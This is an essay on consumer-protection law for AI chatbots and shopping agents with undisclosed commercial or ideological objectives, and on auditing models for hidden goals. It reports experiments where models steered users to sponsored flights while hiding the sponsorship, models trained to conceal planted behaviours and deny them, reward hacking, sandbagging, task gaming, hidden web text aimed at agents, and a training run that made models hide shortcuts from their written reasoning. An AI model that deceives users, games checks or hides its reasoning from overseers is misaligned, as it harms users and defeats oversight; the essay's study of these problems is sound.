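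| All 1,000 photographs | 952 correct (95.2%) | 974 correct (97.4%) |

The retrained system is fairer and more accurate overall, but slightly worse for the majority. A company that advertised "97% accuracy" would have needed the correction for its claim to be true.

Correction doesn't always make a system more accurate. Suppose women hold 40% of the jobs in some profession, and an image generator asked for typical members of it draws women 10% of the time. Raising the figure to 40% makes the pictures more accurate, but raising it to 60% replaces one error with another. A lender that equalizes approval rates between two groups may also predict defaults less well, if the groups' finances differ. It may have good legal or moral reasons to do so, but it would be wrong to advertise the result as the best available prediction.

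The critics are right that the FTC can't treat bias correction as evidence of deception. The agency would have to measure how the correction affects performance on the task the company advertised. But ZwillGen overstates the benefits of bias mitigation when it presents it as making models more accurate in general.

In tenant screening, the theory also protects a fairly narrow group of people. The landlord buys the software and relies on its advertising. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects may never have seen any claim about it, and would usually have to rely on civil rights law.

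### The free speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from punishing people for their opinions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show, and that the government may not "un-bias" their choices. The three advocacy groups argue that training a model involves similar choices. They ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers to print a prominent warning whenever an undisclosed ideology had affected their accuracy, which most Americans would call censorship.

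The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that the FTC would be deciding which views are truthful. The FTC's examples reinforce this worry because they include "equity" and correcting "historical injustices", while critics have found no comparable example of conservative steering. The three groups also note that an earlier executive order on AI lists ideas the administration dislikes, such as "systemic racism". A later administration could use the same theory against a chatbot's answers on vaccines or climate change.

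Moriarty reads the proposal more narrowly and thinks the FTC would punish false claims about a model, not the opinions the model expresses. On that reading, a company could build a left-wing chatbot as long as it didn't lead people to expect something else. The First Amendment leaves the government broad power to punish commercial deception. If a company says "we give our model no instructions on political topics" and its engineers have written several, a court could find the claim false without reading any of the model's answers.

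The difficulty returns when the company has made no such claim. The FTC would have to infer a promise of neutrality and check whether the model's political answers were neutral. Sayyed notes that *Moody* didn't decide how the First Amendment applies to AI outputs, so the outcome is hard to predict. He wants the FTC to apply the same rule to every undisclosed objective, whatever its political slant, which would remove the most obvious constitutional problem.

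Ferguson himself dissented on First Amendment grounds when the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department. The complaint is not public, so it is impossible to say whether he has changed his mind. Several states have accused Snap of calling My AI safe while it gave a supposed 13-year-old advice about sex with an adult. If the federal complaint was similar, it rested on a more specific claim than any in the new proposal.

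### What a disclosure would have to say

The FTC would let a company avoid liability by disclosing that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users ask for and expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The more surprising the objective, the more "persistent and prominent" the notice would have to be. Steptoe notes that the agency gives little guidance on what notice would be adequate.

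TechFreedom, a technology law think tank, argues that requiring this disclosure would be compelled speech, because companies would have to admit to an ideological bias. American courts generally allow the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures. "This brand pays us when you buy through this chat" meets that standard, but "We put equity before accuracy" doesn't, because the company may sincerely believe that its changes made the system more accurate.

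The three advocacy groups suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions they give a model, which users normally don't see. These instructions already exist, so companies wouldn't have to write a new disclosure. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. The administration's own order on government purchases of AI lets vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt.

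Publishing the prompt would expose an instruction to favour a sponsor or a party, but not a preference the developer had trained into the model. Most users wouldn't read a long prompt, so they would still need a short notice beside the answer. The wording of that notice matters, as Trivago's vague reference to "compensation" showed. A shopper would learn almost nothing from a notice saying that answers "may reflect a range of considerations".

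### The case for going further

Some commenters wanted the FTC to do more. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that works on national security, welcomed the proposal as "an important step" in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), but it wants the final version to cover undisclosed influence by foreign governments.

FDD starts with how people use these systems. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. When a search engine shows an AI summary, users click on a source cited in it only 1% of the time. Most of them therefore never see where an answer came from, which makes hidden influences harder to notice. These figures support the FTC's general concern better than the 90% figure alone, although they too are evidence of reliance and not of what users expect.

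FDD's own research found that American language models cite state-aligned media too often on questions about international conflicts. This happens because state outlets publish a great deal, charge nothing and share their articles widely, which makes them easy for models to find. Some governments also write material to influence models, a practice called "model grooming". FDD cites an experiment in which researchers corrupted a dataset. AI systems drew false conclusions in about half of the 450 trials and detected the manipulation in only 6%.

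FDD asks companies that advertise accuracy to keep records of their main data sources. It also asks that chatbots disclose when an answer relies heavily on an adversarial government's material, and compares this to the FTC's existing rule that people who endorse a product must reveal their connection to the seller.

The comparison is imperfect because an influencer knows who is paying, while a developer may not know that a foreign ministry has shaped its training data. The FTC's theory concerns companies that steer deliberately, so it doesn't cover this problem unless the developer knew about the influence and kept quiet. The request for records fits existing law better, because advertisers already need a reasonable basis for objective claims. Labels would also be easier to defend than a disclosure of ideology. Someone can check a label such as "This answer relies mainly on a Russian state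 broadcaster", and FDD stresses that the company wouldn't have to judge whether the broadcaster was right.

### Three invented cases

The theory is easier to assess when it is applied to particular products. The table shows the evidence each case would need.

| | Paid recommendation | Political instruction | Safety refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users believed | The promise of "honest advice", or a survey | A claim of neutrality, or a survey | A survey, and any published safety policy |
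| What the system did | Product choices with and without the instruction | Answers to matched political questions | The refusal itself, or answers with details missing |
| Why it did so | The sponsor's contract and the system prompt | The system prompt or training instructions | The safety instructions |
| Whether it mattered | Prices paid, or a survey | A survey of whether users would switch | Presumed for most claims about health or safety |
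| Hardest point | Separating the sponsor's influence from real quality | Proving a slant when no answer is correct | Showing that users didn't expect it |

A chatbot promises "honest advice on what to buy," but its operator has a contract with a vacuum cleaner maker that pays $20 for each sale. The system prompt tells the model to list that maker's products first whenever they are suitable. Investigators send the model the same 1,000 requests with and without this instruction. The maker's products come first 620 times with the instruction and 180 times without it.

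This is the easiest of the three cases, even though the FTC wrote its proposal with ideology in mind. Moriarty says the theory would protect users' expectation that a chatbot will recommend products in their interest rather than a paid partner's. The company made a specific promise, the contract shows a motive for breaking it, and the test measures the effect. The case doesn't require deciding which vacuum cleaner is best. Even if the maker's products are good, that wouldn't explain why they came first 440 more times when the instruction was present.

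A company could advertise its chatbot as "neutral on politics" while secretly instructing it to describe rent control favourably. An investigator could give the chatbot matched questions about rent control and other housing policies, then ask people who don't know the test's purpose to rate the answers. Their ratings would be open to dispute, because economists and voters disagree about rent control. The instruction itself would be much better evidence because it directly contradicts the advertisement.

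The result should be the same if the company had told the chatbot to criticize rent control. If the company had said nothing about neutrality, the FTC would need proof that users expected neutrality. If it had sold the product as a progressive or a conservative assistant, the case would probably fail. A court could order the company to drop its claim or disclose the instruction, but an order telling the company how to describe rent control would be very hard to defend under the Constitution.

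If a user asks a chatbot for the highest dose of a painkiller that an adult can take, the chatbot may decline and suggest asking a pharmacist. Sayyed argues that an undisclosed safety rule diverts users from their objective in the same formal sense as an undisclosed political rule does. The FTC exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment doesn't protect, but he finds no analysis of deception behind the exemption. It's also unclear whether the exemption would cover this refusal, because information about doses is lawful speech.

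The company has a better defence if the chatbot openly refuses, because the user learns at the moment it matters that it isn't doing what she asked. She can go elsewhere, and she has no false belief about the answer because she didn't get one.

The company loses that defence if it tells the model to leave out the dose while appearing to answer in full. The user then believes she has the best answer the system can give. Under the FTC's test, the company has intentionally produced a worse output to serve another objective, and its good motive makes no difference. It could avoid the problem by adding one sentence to the answer saying it had left out the dose for safety reasons.

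## Chatbots and shopping agents with a commercial interest

Suppose the broadband site replaces its list of plans with a chatbot that recommends a plan after customers describe what they need. The company still earns $80 for Plan A and $10 for Plan B, so it wants the chatbot to favour Plan A. This is the AI case closest to Trivago, because somebody at the company chose the commercial aim and customers don't know about it.

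### Four ways to build in a commercial aim

| Method | On the broadband site | Where an investigator would look |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "Recommend Plan A whenever it is suitable" | The prompt and its earlier versions |
| Training rewards | Training scores an answer higher if the customer then buys a high-commission plan | The scoring rule and training data |
| Paid placement in retrieved results | The chatbot consults an outside price tool, and providers pay that tool to list them first | The tool's output and its contracts |
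| Limits on sellers | The chatbot can search only providers that pay commission | The list of providers it can reach |

A chatbot that searches only some sellers can mislead customers even if it compares the offers it finds impartially. If it searches six of twenty providers and reports "the cheapest plan I found", the statement is true, but a customer who assumes it searched the whole market may overpay.

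Training rewards are the hardest for outsiders to check. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users can't tell whether a developer has biased the answers toward a product unless they can see the training data and methods. General tests of ability may do little to reveal this bias. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), prompting models to include advertisements in their answers lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

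Paid placement in retrieved results already exists on a small scale. Many AI agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, examined 101,363 public servers that offer such tools and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%. In their tests, 226 servers returned advertisements. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destinations.

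Most of the advertisements the researchers could trace to a server's operator were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission on sales. The operator might have listed some of those products anyway, so an unlabelled link doesn't prove that the commission changed the results. The researchers also couldn't examine servers that require a login, so the true number is probably higher.

The tool returns text to the model, which then writes its own answer, so even a proper label reaches the user only if the model includes it.

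### What models did when they had a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, had 23 models recommend flights for a booking company. The system prompt included a suggestion, but not a firm order, to prioritize certain airlines. A simulated customer then asked for a flight, and the model had two to choose from. The sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers who appeared well off and 49% of those who appeared poor.

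In a second experiment, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers used another model to grade the replies and detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when the models brought up the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight above the one the customer wanted, yet it left out the sponsorship in about 98% of the replies that brought up the sponsored flight. A regulator with such transcripts would have to bring a case about omission, because it would have no false statement to challenge.

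The researchers also tried telling the models to serve only the customer. Many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight, and often did so more than 90% of the time. An investigator who read that system prompt without testing these two models would have wrongly concluded that they served only the customer.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. When they raised a sponsored alternative unasked, they concealed the sponsorship about 70% of the time. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates of sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% and zero respectively. Asking for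 a table is easy for customers who know they need protection, but those who trust the chatbot have no reason to do it.

The same team tested how models respond to a user in financial distress when the sponsors are payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials. A program counted these replies by searching for names and phrases, so it would also have counted a warning against payday loans. The researchers checked 30 replies and estimated an error rate below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a rate that low.

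The first attempt at the flight experiment found a sponsored rate of only 4.7%. The model grading the replies ran out of space before giving its verdict, so every trial counted as unclear. In another early run, the grader counted the word "sponsoring" in a model's private reasoning as disclosure to the customer. A regulator should keep every reply and the exact code that graded it, because mistakes like these could defeat its case.

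In both studies, researchers wrote the system prompts and simulated the customers. The studies show that a company could get this behaviour with a sentence or two in the prompt, not that any company has done so. They also can't show whether real people would notice.

### Whether shoppers noticed

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers randomly made one in five books "sponsored", then assigned people to a search page or to a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 235b.

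| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

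Participants named the books they thought were being promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, compared with 14.6% of those who used the secretive one.

The chat format alone made little difference. The large increase came from the instruction to persuade, which a company would have to write. Much of the persuasion seems to have worked by making the alternatives look worse. The models attached warnings to the other books far more often and wrote about 67 fewer words on each. Investigators could measure both in a company's chat logs.

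The labels may have helped despite the headline result. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but the figures are consistent with anything from no effect to a fall of about 12 points. The comparison is also limited because the labelled version ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants.

The study can't show that anyone ended up with a worse book, because the sponsored books were chosen at random. It offers a rough measure of materiality, though. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the three groups that used a persuasive chatbot, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds. A regulator would want the same test with a flight or a loan, where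 much more money is at stake.

### What the providers promise

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements to American adults on ChatGPT's free tier and its cheapest paid tier. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that the answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you". OpenAI also promises to label advertisements and keep them separate from the answer. It chooses them by matching advertisers to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements they have interacted with before. By August, OpenAI had expanded the advertising to several other countries, including the UK and Japan.

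Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would "not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

OpenAI's competitors took different positions early in the year. Google said in January that it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app, as Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, but it made no commitment about the future. Anthropic ran a campaign with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. That line is a promise, and anyone can check it by looking for advertisements in Claude.

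OpenAI's first promise is much too specific to be puffery. But it concerns how ChatGPT produces its answers, so a regulator could prove it false only by showing that advertising had affected those answers. None of the research described here shows this effect.

### How to test OpenAI's promise

The first academic audit of ChatGPT's advertisements used 91 simulated accounts to collect 3,602 advertisements. The researchers found the advertisements "clearly separated" from the text of the answers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. This supports what OpenAI says about layout, but it doesn't establish that the answers are independent, since an advertisement in its own box could still accompany a slanted answer.

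*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, published by the search-marketing software company SE Ranking, comes closer. In 96% of placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This is mildly reassuring, but the study does not show how often ChatGPT would have cited those advertisers without the ads. If that rate were 1%, the observed rate of nearly 4% would be suspicious. An answer could also praise an advertiser's product while citing only independent reviews.

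A better test is possible because OpenAI lets free-tier users turn off advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages. Researchers could ask the same shopping questions from free accounts with and without advertisements, and compare how often ChatGPT recommends each advertiser. For stronger evidence, a cooperating advertiser could run its campaign only on randomly chosen days. If ChatGPT recommended its products more often on those days, the advertising would be the likely cause.

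Testers would have to use the ChatGPT website, not the programming interface (API) that OpenAI sells to software developers. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent the same product questions to both, a fraction of a second apart. The web domains shown as sources overlapped by only 12%, so OpenAI could fairly object that API results don't show what consumers see.

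Neither test would detect a preference that came from training, because it would affect every account every day. To detect one, a regulator would need OpenAI's records of what it rewarded during training and how it decided which version of a model to release. These records matter even more for the second promise. A company might pick the version that keeps people chatting longest, because longer chats leave room for more advertisements. No advertiser would have influenced any answer, but the company wouldn't have optimized the answers only for what is most helpful.

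The European Commission is best placed to request such records. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. The Commission can therefore now use its strongest powers to demand documents and explanations of algorithms.

### The UK's guidance on AI agents

An AI agent can complete a purchase that a chatbot would leave to the user. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a guide for businesses that use agents to deal with customers, states that a business is responsible for its agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guide advises businesses to train the agent to comply with consumer law, have people check its work regularly and fix problems quickly.

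In one of the guide's examples, which closely resembles the broadband site, a deal-comparison service uses an agent to ask customers what they want and recommend the cheapest match. The CMA says the service should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. This advice covers hidden limits on which sellers the agent searches as well as hidden commissions.

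The CMA published a research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), on the same day. One risk it lists is that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", especially if it optimizes for engagement, sales or another commercial objective. Personalization could make it harder for each user to see that the agent is steering them. The paper concludes that an agent that steers or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is "likely to be unlawful".

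Under the comparison with employees, a business can't defend itself by saying that the model made the recommendation. The comparison comes from guidance and not a court ruling, but the general law supports it, since a business can mislead customers without intending to. It is less clear how the guidance applies to a chain of companies. If a tool's operator sells the top place in its results and another company's agent relies on those results, the agent's provider may not know about the payment. The provider would still have misled the user if it had promised an impartial search.

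### Who is misled when software reads the page?

In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue that rules on false advertising, mandatory disclosure and trademarks all assume that somewhere in the transaction "a person is deliberating". That assumption may fail when an agent picks the product and pays for it. They add that a biased algorithm presented as neutral may be much harder to detect than a biased salesperson.

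Suppose a user tells an agent to buy the cheapest suitable vacuum cleaner, and it buys a more expensive one because the manufacturer pays the agent's provider. The user never saw a product page, so no advertisement misled her about the vacuum cleaner. But when she signed up, she believed the agent would follow her instructions. If the provider's words or design created that belief, the provider misled a human in the ordinary way. Bartholomew and Becher's objection therefore has little force in the cases that matter most here, where the provider conceals its own objective.

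The objection that no person is misled is much stronger against sellers who target the agent. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which specially written web pages made AI search engines promote particular products. A seller could hide text that only software reads, telling any visiting agent to rank its vacuum cleaner first. No person reads the text or believes anything because of it, and the Australian and EU tests both depend on a practice's likely effect on people. A regulator could argue that the text deceives the user through her agent, just as a lie to a personal shopper deceives the client. That argument is fairly good if the agent tells her this was the best model. If the agent simply buys the vacuum cleaner, the regulator might do better under a law against unfair practices.

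Disclosure has a similar problem, because an agent can take account of a "sponsored" label that its user never sees. Pouryousef and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, such a label made agents less likely to choose an item, though the effect weakened when the system prompt named a booking platform as the agent's principal. They propose adding a standard marker to each paid item, which the user's software would display regardless of what the model wrote.

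Investigators can test the effect of a misleading claim more directly on a shopping agent than on a human shopper. They can rerun the agent a thousand times with the claim removed and count how often it buys something else, but they cannot have a customer make the original choice again without having seen the claim.

### Who is the average consumer when every answer differs?

EU law judges a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) compares this test with the American reasonable-consumer test. Both developed for messages that many people see, such as the Trivago advertisements shown to millions of Australians. A chatbot, however, writes a new answer each time.

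Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real product questions, three times each. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The recommended products often changed between repeats, and for 27% to 40% of the questions, a system called something "the best" in some of its answers but not in others. The test accounts had no chat history, so personalization would probably add to the differences.

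Variation in what a chatbot tells different users need not prevent a misleading-conduct claim. The average consumer is a standard for interpreting a message, so a court can apply it to a message that only one person received. The EU's Court of Justice has held that misleading a single customer is enough. A regulator can also focus on what all users share, such as a promise on the home page or an instruction in the system prompt. The phrase "my pick" may also count as a representation, because an ordinary person could take it to mean that the system had weighed the options on the user's behalf.

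Because the answers vary, a few screenshots can't show how many people received a slanted one. The regulator would need company logs or repeated tests to find out, and the penalty may depend on the number.

The test is harder to apply to personalized persuasion. EU and American law both allow a court to consider the average member of a group that a seller has targeted, such as children. A chatbot may know one user's budget, illnesses and worries, and choose the argument most likely to work on that person, even if the average consumer might have resisted it. To protect that user, a court would have to treat her as a group of one, which would extend the existing rule considerably.

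### A duty of loyalty

Misleading-conduct law no longer applies once the user knows the truth. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, more than half of the shoppers who were given a warning and labels still picked a sponsored book. If the disclosure was adequate, the chatbot didn't mislead them, however skilfully it tried to persuade them.

A duty of loyalty would go further and require a provider to act in its user's interest. A regulator enforcing it would not have to prove what the user believed. Lawyers and trustees already owe this duty to the people they serve, as Schwab's advisory businesses did to their clients. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries", and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a general duty of loyalty toward people who entrust companies with their data. These proposals began with privacy,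 but they apply at least as well to an agent that can use a person's credit card.

Bartholomew and Becher's own remedies are more modest. They would require standard, independently audited labels showing whether an agent favours affiliated sellers. They would also let users move their preferences and purchase history to a rival agent, and switch off automated buying when a purchase has personal or political significance. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial objectives altogether, which in practice is close to a duty of loyalty.

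The most obvious cost is lost revenue. OpenAI says that advertisements help pay for the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models such a platform and finds that a cap on advertising reduces the damage advertisements do to the answers, but also reduces the revenue that gives the platform a reason to invest in quality. A moderate cap can still leave users of some cheaper tiers better off. The result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that a total ban could harm people who can't afford a subscription.

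Uncertainty is another drawback. Dickinson warns that vague bans on "manipulation" cast doubt on whether truthful but persuasive offers are legal. He also cites research linking the EU's privacy law to fewer new apps and more concentrated markets. A duty to serve the user's best interest would be vaguer still. Either a $90 vacuum cleaner that lasts three years or a $200 one that lasts ten could be in the user's best interest, and a court would have to second-guess the recommendation. Lina Khan and David Pozen also objected to Balkin's idea because a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from conduct that loyalty to users would forbid.

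A narrower duty would avoid much of this. If an agent claims to act for the user, the law could forbid its provider to let payments from sellers affect its recommendations. A shop's own assistant could still sell the shop's goods, because customers expect that. A regulator could prove a breach from contracts, system prompts and tests, without deciding which vacuum cleaner was best. The ban would have to cover ordinary commissions as well as payments for a better position. Otherwise the broadband site could keep favouring Plan A because of its $80 commission and truthfully say that no provider had paid to come first.

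## Can a hidden objective in a trained model be proved?

Contracts and system prompts can prove a commercial aim that somebody wrote down. If the broadband site's chatbot came to favour Plan A during training, there may be no such document, and an investigator would have to look for the objective in the model itself. Researchers have practised this on models in which they planted a hidden behaviour. In the largest such exercise described here, the best tool found the behaviour 58% of the time. No current method can prove that a model has no hidden objective.

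### How a model acquires a goal that no document records

A developer who wants a chatbot to give good advice has to train it on a measurable stand-in, because no computer can measure how good advice is. The broadband company might ask customers to rate each conversation from one to five stars, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones.

Good advice usually earns good ratings, but customers rate the chatbot's advice before they have paid a bill. Suppose customers who already like Plan A give an average of 4.8 stars when the chatbot agrees with them and 3.9 when it recommends the cheaper Plan B. Training the model to increase its ratings will push it toward agreeing. The company's files will contain the ratings and the instruction to increase them, but nothing about flattering customers' existing preferences.

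Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a developer who wants working software may score a model's program with 20 tests. The model can pass them all by writing a program that recognizes the 20 inputs and returns stored answers. Volkswagen's software recognized the emissions test in a similar way, but in the model's case no engineer asked for a program that recognizes tests.

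It is hard to say when a tendency like this amounts to a goal. If customers began to reward bluntness, a model with a habit of agreeing would go on agreeing, while a model that pursued high ratings would become blunt once it had evidence of the change. The two models give identical advice until someone tests them in a situation where a habit and a goal would lead to different answers.

### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

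Nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary commercial model has learned, so an auditor who examines such a model has nothing to check the findings against. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in a model, training the model to conceal it, and giving the model to auditors who don't know what to look for.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model that had a reward-hacking objective to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. So auditors can sometimes uncover an objective a model has learned to hide. But three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

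Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models to test it on. All were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. Several of these behaviours would interest a consumer regulator. One model subtly promoted itself when summarizing information, another steered conversations toward an emotional bond with the user, and a third favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy.

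Half the models learned their behaviour from 6,000 sample conversations, 3,000 of which displayed it. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictional model showed the behaviour. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. The milder method gave the model evasive answers to imitate, and the stronger one also penalized confessions.

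The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then listed ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if another model judged at least one guess correct. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent could do besides chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
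| Have the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Write the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Read results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjust the model's internal numbers to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful methods, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without the helper model, these methods did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well.

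A model's training made an even bigger difference. Having the model continue plain text worked in 86.6% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder concealment training. On models that had learned it from conversations and received the stronger concealment training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

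The lower figure is probably the better guide to the broadband chatbot. The document-trained models were trained on thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour, and a model that continues plain text can easily reproduce one. A chatbot trained on star ratings would have no such descriptions. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best imitates future models, and that a behaviour instilled by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely.

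### False alarms

A 58% success rate doesn't measure false alarms, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed with the tenth. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

Some evidence suggests that this could happen often. When the researchers adjusted models to be more honest, the models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time investigating it. Agents that read Petri's results also used many of their questions to pursue ideas from those results, such as a drive for self-preservation. A regulator who relied on a confession obtained this way could accuse a company of something its product doesn't do.

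The agents sometimes found the right evidence but misread it. One model grew drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but agents took it for flattery. An expert who made that mistake in court would be giving the wrong explanation for a real pattern.

### Which access a regulator should ask for

Access to a model's weights did not consistently improve audits. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models with stronger concealment training. The three best tools were all black-box tests, which do not use the model's internals.

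A member of the public could not run these tests on an ordinary chatbot, however, because a chat window doesn't let users write the first words of the reply or remove the conversation format. A regulator would need the developer to provide a less restricted connection to the model. That is a much smaller request than asking for a copy of the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

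Black-box access isn't always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise in which auditors who had only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Training data may be better evidence than either. Anyone allowed to read the 6,000 sample conversations would have noticed what half of them had in common. Star ratings reveal less, but an investigator could still compare the scores of answers that agreed with customers to the scores of answers that didn't. A gap of 0.9 stars would show what the training rewarded and suggest what the model had learned.

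The company could test that suggestion by retraining the chatbot without the ratings from customers who already had a favourite plan. If the new version stopped favouring Plan A, those ratings were very probably the cause. This is the closest equivalent to rerunning a ranking formula with every commission set to zero. Retraining requires the data, the training code and a lot of computing power, although repeating only the last stage may be enough. A power to demand existing documents doesn't obviously include a power to order a new experiment, so a regulator might have to negotiate for one.

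### Behaviour across many prompts

Courts already accept evidence from repeated tests, and an investigator can gather it without understanding how the model works. The investigator usually sends the model pairs of requests that differ in one detail. Suppose 500 test customers say they have heard good things about Plan A, and 500 others with identical needs don't. If the chatbot recommends Plan A to 70% of the first group and 20% of the second, the remark clearly changed its advice.

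The reason is less clear. The model may agree with people because agreement earned high ratings. It may treat the remark as a sign of what the customer values, as a good human adviser would. Or it may imitate salespeople in the text it learned from. Investigators can narrow down the explanations with more pairs, for example by having the customer say that a neighbour dislikes Plan A for reasons unrelated to the customer's needs.

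*Why do models task game*, which mainly studies the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro, runs into the same difficulty. Task gaming means satisfying the check on a task without properly doing the task. In one exercise, the model has to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds. Rates of bad behaviour were correlated across different tasks, including questions about a software tool that didn't exist. A general tendency to bluff might explain this, but so might another common cause, such as the developer's priorities.

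A large sample can also miss a behaviour with a rare trigger. If a model slants its advice in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no example. One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. When it had the model write the user's messages, some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed up the clue. It then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Both versions had the milder concealment training.

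### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An investigator might find a line there such as "the customer seems keen on Plan A, so agreeing will earn a better rating", which may be similar to the candid email that wins a case against a human seller. However, training shapes the reasoning as well as the answers, and it can remove such lines without changing the conduct.

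Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, that penalized a model for taking shortcuts. Google meant the penalty to apply to the model's work, but it accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The model was therefore more likely to lose points for a shortcut it openly discussed than for one it took silently.

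| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without any mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

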